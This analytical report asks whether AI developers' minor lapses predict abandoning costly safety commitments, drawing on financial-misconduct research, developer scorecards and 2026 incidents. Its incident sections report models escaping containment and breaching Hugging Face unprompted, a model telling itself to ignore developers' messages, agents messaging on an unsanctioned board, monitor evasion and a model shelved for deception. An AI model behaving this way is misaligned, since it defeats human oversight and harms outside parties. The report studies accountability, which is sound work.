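Accidents depend partly on luck and engineering, but financial misconduct usually happens because someone chooses to break a rule. Misconduct records are therefore more relevant to whether an AI developer will keep an expensive promise. American financial advisers and investment firms also have to disclose their past offenses, so researchers can count those who never offended again.

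### Advisers who offend again

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a misconduct record. Their data covered all 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, final regulatory penalties and concluded criminal cases, but not complaints that clients had withdrawn or lost. In a typical year, 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure. The share with a record has barely changed since, at about one in fifteen in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024).

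Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, to see how well a record predicts new misconduct. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new disclosure that year. Adding this to the average of 0.6% gives 3%, which matches their main finding that past offenders are five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

But the average includes past offenders. If 7.3% of advisers have a record and their yearly misconduct rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than that of other advisers, the rates are roughly 2.8% for advisers with a record and 0.4% for those without. That gives a relative risk of between six and seven and a likelihood ratio of a little under 5. Only about a third of each year's offenders already had a record, so a client who refused to deal with past offenders would avoid roughly that share of new misconduct.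 About 97% of the advisers the client turned away would have had no new disclosure that year.

The link weakens with time. After a disclosure, an adviser had an 11% chance of another in the first year, about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. Some of the early repeats may not be new offenses, since an adviser who sold one bad product to many clients could face complaints for several years. This explanation is much less likely for the ninth year, when the rate was still more than twice the average.

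Among currently registered advisers with a record, 73% had only one misconduct disclosure and 27% had two or more. *When bad financial advisers happen to good people* (2019), a news release about the study, also puts the share of repeat offenders at about a quarter, but the published abstract puts it at roughly a third. A March 2016 draft by Egan and colleagues reported 38%, so they may have revised the count without updating the abstract. The share who never reoffend in their whole career must be lower than 73%, because the data followed advisers for an average of only 3.6 years after their first disclosure. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, though, only about 2% would have become repeat offenders in that time.

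Egan and colleagues contrast adviser misconduct with medical malpractice, which they consider mostly random. They put the yearly rate of malpractice at about 1%, similar to the rate of adviser misconduct, but say that malpractice affects more than half of doctors. These two malpractice figures probably measure different things, because at 1% a year it would take 50 years to reach half of all doctors, even if no doctor were affected twice. The contrast is plausible, but the numbers don't establish its size.

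Luck also plays some part in advisers' records. About a quarter of the disputes allege that an adviser sold "unsuitable" investments, and clients are presumably more likely to complain about those after losing money. Disclosures rose after the financial crisis, which may reflect the markets more than advisers' honesty. To check that they were measuring dishonesty, the researchers repeated the analysis with only clearer cases, such as forgery and unauthorized trading, and found that past misconduct still strongly predicted new misconduct.

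### Differences between firms

Misconduct rates also differed between companies, although a company's staff and managers change, so an adviser's habits may be a poor guide to the company. Among firms with at least 100 advisers, 5% of advisers at the median firm had misconduct records, and at a quarter of the firms more than 10% did. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost one adviser in five had a record, compared with one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

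Exposure can explain part of such gaps, since an adviser who never deals with clients has little chance to mislead one. When Egan and colleagues counted only advisers in client-facing jobs, Oppenheimer's share rose from 19% to between 25% and 28%.

Firms with more misconduct in one year also tended to have more in the next, though the link was fairly weak. A firm whose share of advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher than another's had a share about a third of a point higher the following year, after adjusting for features such as size and location. The misconduct rate was about 37% higher at firms where an owner or executive had a record than at other firms.

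This persistence could come from a few bad advisers who stay at the same firm, but the firms' own standards also seem to matter. Firms with more misconduct were less likely to part with an adviser after a new offense. They also hired more advisers with recent offenses.

### From minor violations to fraud

Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, tested whether firms' disclosures predict a more serious outcome, fraud. Investment managers file a form with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The form lists past regulatory, civil and criminal violations by the firm, its employees and its affiliates, along with conflicts of interest and some facts about how the firm is monitored. Dimmock and Gerken used forms from 2001 to 2006 to estimate the risk of fraud at each firm, including those that never committed any. An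 investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest estimated risk would have escaped 29% of the frauds and over 40% of the losses from fraud.

Those figures come from the same years that the researchers used to fit the model, so they may overstate how well the model predicts later frauds. Farizo and Gerken (2018) released the data for a follow-up that tested the unchanged model on frauds discovered after the article came out. The model caught about 20% of frauds from 2007 through 2011 and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the clean firms. Its results became erratic after 2011 because investigators had found few frauds from the most recent years.

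The model still predicted fraud in later data, but less well than before. One reason may be that many of the early frauds belonged to a single scandal, in which mutual funds let favored investors trade after the day's price had been set. The original model was especially good at identifying those firms. Regulators and investment managers may also have changed their behavior.

The follow-up fitted a new model to about 128,000 yearly filings from 2000 through 2015. Its counts show how many false alarms each warning sign would produce:

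| Warning sign | Outcome | Frauds caught | Clean filings flagged | Flagged filings followed by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any past violation | Fraud under way in the next year | 47% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Full model | Fraud under way in the next year | 27% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Full model | New fraud begins in the next year | 30% | 5% | 1.0% |

The last row is closest to a forecast. Of the 6,479 filings the model flagged, only 68 came from firms that began a known fraud the next year. Some of the other firms may have begun frauds that nobody has found. The predictive value is higher in the second row partly because a typical fraud lasted three years, so flagging the same fraud each year could count as three successes.

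The first row is the better evidence on small lapses because many of the past violations were minor. Firms with a past violation were about three and a half times as likely to have a fraud under way as firms without one. Surprisingly, a past fraud did not clearly predict another, but few firms with a past fraud were still in business, so the test could easily have missed a link.

Size probably explains some of the link with past violations, as it did with injuries and deaths at mines. The model adjusted for how much money a firm managed, but not for how many people it employed.

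At the same rate of false alarms, the model predicted 62% of frauds by individual employees but only 21% of those involving senior executives. Past civil and criminal violations were clearly linked only to the employees' frauds. Senior executives would normally make the decision to drop an expensive safety commitment, so the weaker result is more relevant to AI developers. Executives who plan to break a rule can also arrange their firm's policies to make detection harder, which a rogue employee usually can't.

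### Cheap rules and expensive ones

These studies don't settle whether a company that keeps its promises when little money is at stake will also keep them when far more is. Suppose keeping a promise to publish a safety report costs a company $100,000, and keeping a promise to delay a product costs it $1 billion. If the company publishes the report, we learn that it will spend $100,000 to keep its word, which is very weak evidence that it would spend $1 billion. It may even publish mainly for show, because outsiders can easily check whether a report exists.

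If the company refuses to spend the $100,000, it seems strange to expect it to spend $1 billion on an equally important promise. Breaking a cheap promise could therefore be more informative than keeping one. But this inference holds only if someone decided to break the promise and the company considers both promises equally important. A late report might be an oversight. Or the managers may regard reports as paperwork and delays as what keeps people safe, in which case they might neglect the reports and still pay for the delays.

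Neither study of financial misconduct measured how much it would have cost the offenders to obey the rules. Egan and colleagues separated out more severe misconduct, but the stakes were hardly any higher, with a median settlement of $47,000 or $50,000 under their two stricter definitions, compared with $40,000 for all misconduct. They also applied each stricter definition to both the earlier and the later offenses, so the test doesn't show whether minor offenses lead to severe ones.

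Even the ordinary offenses in their data were more serious than a lapse that did little or no harm. Complaints that clients had withdrawn or lost, their closest evidence on lesser events, also predicted later misconduct to some extent. Repeat offenders were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular type of offense if they had committed that type before. A record therefore partly predicts repeats of the same offense, which is a reason for caution about using it to predict a very different kind of breach.

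The fraud research goes further by linking violations, often minor ones, to frauds with a median loss of $2.7 million. The harm to clients is much greater, but that is different from what it costs to obey a rule. A manager who doesn't steal gives up money he could have stolen, whereas a company that delays a product may lose customers and investors it already has. The research also didn't record when an honest choice suddenly became much more expensive, so it can't show how firms behaved when that happened.

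The best hint about costs comes from how firms treat advisers they have caught. Advisers who kept their jobs after misconduct brought in about $52,000 more revenue a year than those who lost their jobs. This suggests that firms enforce their standards less strictly when enforcement is expensive, though productive advisers may also have been less likely to quit. Egan and colleagues estimated that parting with an offender saves about $55,000 in the first year, because offenders are 10 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct and the average settlement is $550,000. On those figures the decision is close, and a firm would gain by keeping a moderately more profitable adviser. But the researchers did not test whether firms that had been lax about inexpensive matters were the ones that kept their most profitable offenders.

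### Penalties after a first breach

Advisers' later records also depend on what happened to them after they were caught. In the year after misconduct, 48% left their firms, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who left, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, typically at firms that paid less and employed more advisers with misconduct records. Larger settlements made it more likely that an adviser would leave and less likely that another firm would hire them.

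These penalties could distort the link between past and future misconduct in either direction. About 27% of offenders left the industry within a year and could no longer mislead its clients. If they were the worst offenders, the advisers who remained would make a misconduct record look less dangerous than it is. The penalties may also have frightened some of the remaining advisers into behaving better. But an adviser who moves to a more tolerant firm may find it easier to offend again.

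Closer scrutiny of past offenders adds detection bias, but it may also deter some new offenses. In the fraud follow-up, firms with a past fraud seemed less likely to continue a new one from year to year. The evidence was weak, but it would fit with regulators catching them sooner.

An AI developer that misses a promised report doesn't lose a license or have to find a new employer, as an adviser might after misconduct. If the developer suffers no penalty, its managers may conclude that the next promise is also optional, and its record could be a stronger warning than an adviser's. But if the lapse causes a scandal that drives away customers, the managers may take more care with later promises, which would make the lapse a weaker warning.

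## What is recorded about AI developers' lapses and costly decisions

AI developers have no register of past offenses like the one American financial advisers must disclose theirs in, so outsiders have to piece together developers' records from scorecards, company announcements and news reports. Two scorecards each apply a single method to many developers, which makes them the closest thing AI has to the industry-wide inspections of refineries and coal mines.

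### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could use to run the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

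The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Even OpenAI missed five of the 30 indicators, so every company has lapses if any missed indicator counts as one.

Many of the missed indicators may not be lapses. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have protected its weights well without telling anyone how. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17%. However, Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about security could weaken it. Some of the companies also do little model-building of their own.

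Failing to disclose information more clearly breaches the commitment to publish reports about a model's abilities, limitations and risks. OpenAI had the best score of any company, but it missed two of the seven indicators for that commitment because the researchers found no adequate account of its main model's limitations or appropriate uses. On the researchers' reading, OpenAI had broken part of the commitment.

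The scores can be too generous as well. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The evidence stops three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, so that lapse didn't affect Google's score of 77%.

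### A report card for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, three of them Chinese. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

| Developer | White House score | Index score (A = 4.0, F = 0) | Published a safety framework | Weakened a pledge to pause |
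|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 80% | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 83% | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 77% (as Google) | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (US) | 67% | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | Not scored | 0.88 | No | Not reported |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Not scored | 0.87 | No | Not reported |
| xAI (US) | Not scored | 0.65 | Yes | Not reported |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not scored | 0.47 | No | Not reported |
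| Mistral (France) | Not scored | 0.33 | No | Not reported |

A low score on this index means the experts thought a company's practices were inadequate, whether or not the company had promised better. By that standard, every developer again fell short. None scored above a C+ overall, and the best grade for preparing to control future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities was a D+.

The experts also found some lapses in the stricter sense. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their own policies on how to treat whistleblowers.

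The last column of the table is the most awkward for anyone who judges developers by their broken promises. The four developers that weakened their pledges to pause are also the four with the highest scores. Someone who counted only weakened pledges would rank them as the worst of the nine, while DeepSeek and Mistral would look spotless. A developer without a safety framework has few detailed promises to weaken. (It may still have broken a broader one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, pledged at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish such a framework.)

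Only four companies appear on both scorecards. The institute chose developers mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, which left out Microsoft and Amazon, two of the better performers in the White House study. That study included no Chinese developers because none had signed the commitments.

Comparing the Chinese companies with the American ones is also harder than it looks from the table. China relies more on binding rules, so a Chinese developer may have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, and the experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for working under those rules.

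Changes in the grades over time are also difficult to interpret. Four developers did worse than in the previous edition and only Meta did better, but the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it didn't answer the institute's survey, so the missing answers may explain some of the fall.

### Incident reports required by law

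New laws may eventually produce a better record because they make reporting mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the EU presumes its rule applies above 10<sup>25</sup>, so neither law covers many developers of smaller models.

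OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures under both laws to the models it has released and to some models it uses only internally, if they might get around human oversight. Covering internal models matters because several of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened before the models were released.

For now, outsiders can't use these legal reports to compare developers. The reports go to regulators, and California's yearly summaries, due to start in 2027, will not identify companies. California also requires reports only of catastrophes, deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A model uploading a user's file to a public website without asking would usually be far too minor to qualify.

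Below that bar, developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. When OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a batch of incidents in September 2026, Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

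### Number, severity, repetition and correction

Every developer on the scorecards falls short somewhere, so any useful difference between them is probably in how many lapses they have, how serious the lapses are, whether they recur, and whether the developer fixes the cause.

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were working with reduced safeguards so that the company could test the full extent of their hacking abilities. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

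Other developers besides OpenAI have had incidents. MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic had found Claude doing something similar, and that Meta had disclosed one of its models hacked another company during an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute also describes an incident at Alibaba in which an AI agent acted without permission.

A model can misbehave without its developer having broken a rule. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents, and that open-weight models (those anyone can download) did worst. These results are mainly evidence about products. Misbehavior becomes evidence of a lapse if the developer had promised or required containment and its controls failed, as OpenAI's did in July.

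The number of known lapses is a poor guide to how serious they are. Fried and Sabin's six incidents include a model that uploaded an image to a public site to search for similar images, and an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found such instructions in 27 of the unreleased model's summaries of its own work.

OpenAI also had two containment failures within three months. In August it announced tighter security for its research environments. On September 20 an internal model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of web addresses, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Two failures of the same kind are more worrying than two unrelated mistakes. Financial advisers were also especially likely to repeat the same type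 of offense.

But the repetition doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless in between. A more capable model can find gaps that earlier ones missed, so a developer might improve its controls and still fall behind. Chen told Axios that both causes contributed, since OpenAI had lacked some security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected.

There is some evidence that developers correct their lapses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training without live internet access. Those changes directly address the September failure, but it is too early to know whether they will last. Upper Big Branch also cut its violations quickly after a warning, but they rose again before the explosion. In a brief comment, the outside experts who graded Alibaba said it had "properly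 addressed" its own incident.

### Decisions when safety was expensive

AI developers have recently made several decisions at costly thresholds, and they point in different directions.

| Developer | Decision | Apparent cost or benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | Lost development time |
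| OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra in September after adding safeguards, despite its "Critical" hacking ability | Avoided a longer delay |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release | Lost a release |
| Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026 | Kept the freedom to continue |
| Anthropic | Refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions | Lost the contract |
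| Google DeepMind and Meta | Weakened or removed their pledges to pause | Kept the freedom to continue |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards both during development and before release once a model reaches the "Critical" level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the possibility that Astra had reached "Critical" and the Hugging Face breach as the reasons for the pause.

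On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, initially to businesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The framework allows a release if safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers on whether they do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the release kept OpenAI's promise.

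Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions.

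This is evidence that a developer with many known lapses can still make a costly choice for safety. But the cost may have been modest, because OpenAI was already rolling out GPT-6.2 models in November. Releasing a deceptive model soon after the Hugging Face breach could also have been very costly, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Its earlier policy committed it to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, but its new policy commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One expert who worked on the Future of Life Institute's grades said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic maintains that its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company also argued in August that its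 safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

The best argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every developer makes its pause depend on the others, perhaps none will pause.

Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it, so this was not a lapse in the strict sense, and a list of broken promises would leave it out. For anyone who was relying on the pledge, however, the result is much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

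Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance is the clearest case of a developer giving up money to keep a limit. Even so, when reporters asked about the company's possible role in a later military strike, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, which suggests that the company could not check whether customers followed its rules.

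Comparable decisions by Chinese developers are much harder to find. Z.ai largely defers to government guidance on extreme risks, which the institute's experts called "complete passivity." If a Chinese developer delayed a model because regulators ordered it to, the delay would be little evidence of what the company would do by choice. The same is true in the United States, where the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June.

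So far, OpenAI has disclosed a long list of incidents and has also paused more visibly than its competitors. This could suggest that lapses predict caution, but a simpler explanation is that discovering an escaped model gives a company a reason to pause, which a developer that finds no escapes doesn't have. Anthropic may have needed no pause because its safeguards worked, or it may have judged similar problems less severely, and we can't tell which from its statement alone.

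### How disclosure changes the record

Much of what we know about the incidents of 2026 depends on who investigated and who published. A developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report, however its models behaved. The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

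On the scorecards, by contrast, missing evidence usually lowers a company's score. DeepSeek has a failing grade on the Index, partly because it has published so little. Yet some of the experts pointed out that there were no reported cases of it retaliating against whistleblowers. Its bad score and its clean incident record may both come from a lack of information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practices.

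Delays in disclosure also affect comparisons between developers. The earliest of the six incidents that Fried and Sabin described took place in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. Anyone who compared developers in August 2026 would have missed all six. The Index's evidence ends even earlier, before the Hugging Face breach.

Some lists also count precautions as failures. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes a decision to stop work until safeguards improved. Including it may be reasonable, since the database tracks hazards and the model was potentially dangerous. But a researcher who measured carelessness by the number of entries would count the pause against OpenAI.

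Better monitoring can make a developer look worse too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI will probably find more incidents as a result, even if the model behaves no worse than before.

The number of recorded lapses could fall if models become better at hiding what they do. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. That is encouraging, and it fits the company's other alignment tests. But if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less there.

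New commitments also give a developer more ways to lapse. On the day it confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). If OpenAI makes this a firm commitment and then skips the documentation for one run, it will have a lapse on its record, while a competitor that never made the commitment could skip it every time without one.

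## How to build a fair comparison of AI developers

Neither the White House study nor the AI Safety Index tests whether developers with more lapses are more likely to abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive. Researchers could test this, but they would have to settle most of their rules before looking at the results, because each choice left until later gives them a chance to favor the answer they expect.

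### Which developers to include

Researchers should choose developers by a rule that ignores both lapses and failures. This principle is easy to break by accident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. It included companies that had kept a promise, made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish such a plan. Six more companies, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had made the promise but published nothing. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of the plans, but anyone who reused the 12 companies to study broken promises would miss all six.

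A comparison is fairer if it starts with every developer required to publish a document, including those that have not done so. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counts the missing summaries as well as the published ones. In its preliminary figures, about a third of the required summaries were missing.

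Training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) is a good basis for the rule, because it doesn't depend on whether a developer keeps its promises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, lists 33 models released or announced by about mid-2025 that it estimates took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. They came from 12 developers. Stelling and colleagues also had 12, but only six are in both groups. The compute rule brings in three of the companies that never published a plan: Mistral, Inflection AI and Z.ai.

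| Rule | Developers it includes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety plan after Seoul | 12 | Leaves out those that broke the promise |
| Trained a model with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| Trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | xAI and probably Anthropic | Far too few to compare |
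| Trained a model with over a tenth of the compute of the largest one | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and probably Google | Still very few |
| Counts as a "large frontier developer" in California | About five to eight | Politicians set the cut-off |

The three compute rows use Epoch's list, so a researcher starting now would need a newer one. Developers often keep their compute secret, and Epoch then has to infer it, for example from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also could not confidently exclude 22 models that were probably below 10<sup>25</sup>. A study should therefore run its analysis both with and without the developers near that threshold.

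A fixed cut-off also lets in more developers as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A cut-off relative to the largest model avoids this problem, but only about three models a year have typically come within a tenth of the largest.

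Legal definitions are convenient because a regulator may keep a list of the companies they cover. California's strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue over $500 million. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies qualify. The revenue limit was originally $100 million, and raising it was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A list that depends partly on lobbying is a poor basis for research, because companies that successfully lobbied to be excluded may differ from the rest.

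The 10<sup>25</sup> rule is probably the best of these because it includes the most developers without looking at their conduct. Researchers should draw up the list on a set date and follow everyone on it, including any developer that later closes or stops training large models. Dropping those developers would repeat the mistake of studying only survivors.

### Counting developers or decisions

Counting release decisions instead of developers would give a larger sample than twelve, but it isn't obvious what counts as one decision. Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The AI Accountability Lab plans to treat OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol as two models even if one is the base for the other. If variants are counted separately, a developer that releases many of them could have what was really one decision entered in the dataset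 many times.

Even clearly separate decisions by one company are not independent, because the same executives make them under the same policy and with the same investors to satisfy. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list, Google six and Anthropic five. If OpenAI's leaders treat every release the same way, we learn little more from studying all eight than from studying one.

Decisions by the same company may be alike, so counting each one as an independent case can overstate the evidence. Statisticians adjust for this with a number, ρ, which is 0 if decisions by the same company are no more alike than decisions by different companies, and 1 if they are always the same. In a simple case, *n* decisions by one company give as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten decisions count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, so a study of ten developers with ten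 decisions each would have the equivalent of about 18 independent decisions instead of 100.

Developers also influence each other. Under Anthropic's new policy, whether the company pauses depends partly on what its competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors. If one company releases a dangerous model and three others relax their rules in response, all four failures have the same origin.

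The best compromise is to record every decision but compare developers rather than individual decisions. Recording more decisions gives a better estimate of how often each developer keeps its commitments. It also lets researchers compare a developer with itself over time, for example by checking whether it kept fewer commitments in the year after a series of lapses.

### Recording lapses before anyone knows the result

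A lapse can help predict a failure only if it happened first, so coders (the people who read and classify the evidence) need to know when each lapse happened and when it became public. If a company discloses a lapse months later, a study of whether lapses come before failures can still count it, but outsiders could not have used it in a forecast before the disclosure.

The people coding safety lapses should also not know the outcomes. After the Hugging Face breach, a coder reading an old OpenAI document is likely to see a vague sentence about security as a warning sign, and to read the same sentence more charitably in a competitor's document. One solution is to have one group code the lapses, using documents that predate the outcome and have company names removed, and another group code the outcomes. But well-known incidents are hard to disguise. Coding the lapses now and publishing the results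 before the next costly decisions would be more reliable, because the coders couldn't yet know the outcomes.

Wang and colleagues' White House study offers a good model for the coding. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people who each gave positive scores at random 53% of the time would agree on about half, so by that rough standard the coders got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments.

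Vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a company can hardly break a promise to consider something. They also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The Future of Life Institute found that updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides. Researchers should therefore code each commitment as kept, breached, impossible to tell, or not applicable.

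Researchers should divide the number of breaches by the number of commitments that a company could have breached. A developer with 40 checkable commitments and four breaches has broken 10% of them, while one with two commitments and one breach has broken half. A company can lower this rate by adding easy promises, so researchers should also report the number of commitments. They should count late paperwork separately from containment failures, since only some kinds of violation predicted crashes in trucking.

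Researchers should decide how severe each type of lapse is before they see the scores, because changing the weights can change which company looks worst. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it considered much more than the companies' published plans.

Coders also have to search equally hard for every developer's lapses. The AI Accountability Lab found some training-data summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documents, so a hurried coder would have marked them as missing. Wang and colleagues ran the same automated search for every company and indicator, in addition to searching by hand, but they used only what the companies had published. A study of lapses would also need news reports and outside investigations, and journalists give OpenAI much more attention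 than Aramco. Counting only lapses that a standard search could have found at any of the developers would reduce this detection bias, but it would exclude some of the most serious ones.

Coders should have no stake in the results. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their organization, SaferAI, had helped write the safety plan of the Emirati company G42, which ranked third of the 12 companies they scored. The score may be fair, but it would be easier to trust if other people had assigned it.

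### What counts as a failure

A costly threshold can lead to more than two results. Suppose a developer has promised that an outside laboratory will test any model with dangerous hacking abilities before release, and the test will take two months. The developer could respond in four ways:

- **Kept:** it waits for the test and loses two months of sales.
- **Delayed:** it releases the model on time and has the test done afterward.
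- **Rewritten:** it changes its policy to allow a quick internal test, then releases the model.
- **Bypassed:** it leaves the promise in place and releases the model without any test.

"Delayed" means the safety measure came late. If the developer postponed the product to wait for the test, it kept its promise.

Developers are hardest to compare when they have rewritten their promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. For example, xAI's draft safety plan contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version of August 2025 removed them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI therefore crossed a threshold if judged by the draft but not if judged by the final version, though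 a company might fairly object that a draft is not yet a promise.

Researchers could judge each decision by the policy in force six months earlier. A company that weakens a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep would then count as having rewritten it. Reviewers could compare the old and new texts without knowing which company wrote them, and record whether the new one offers less protection. The six-month gap is arbitrary, so researchers should choose its length before looking at the cases.

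Researchers comparing AI developers have to decide in advance which results count as failures. If only bypassed promises count, companies can avoid failing by rewriting their policies. If every rewrite counts, a company that replaces an outdated test with a stricter one will be recorded as a failure. The most defensible choice is to count bypassed promises and rewrites that weaken protection, and to analyze late safety measures separately.

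### Developers that never faced the choice

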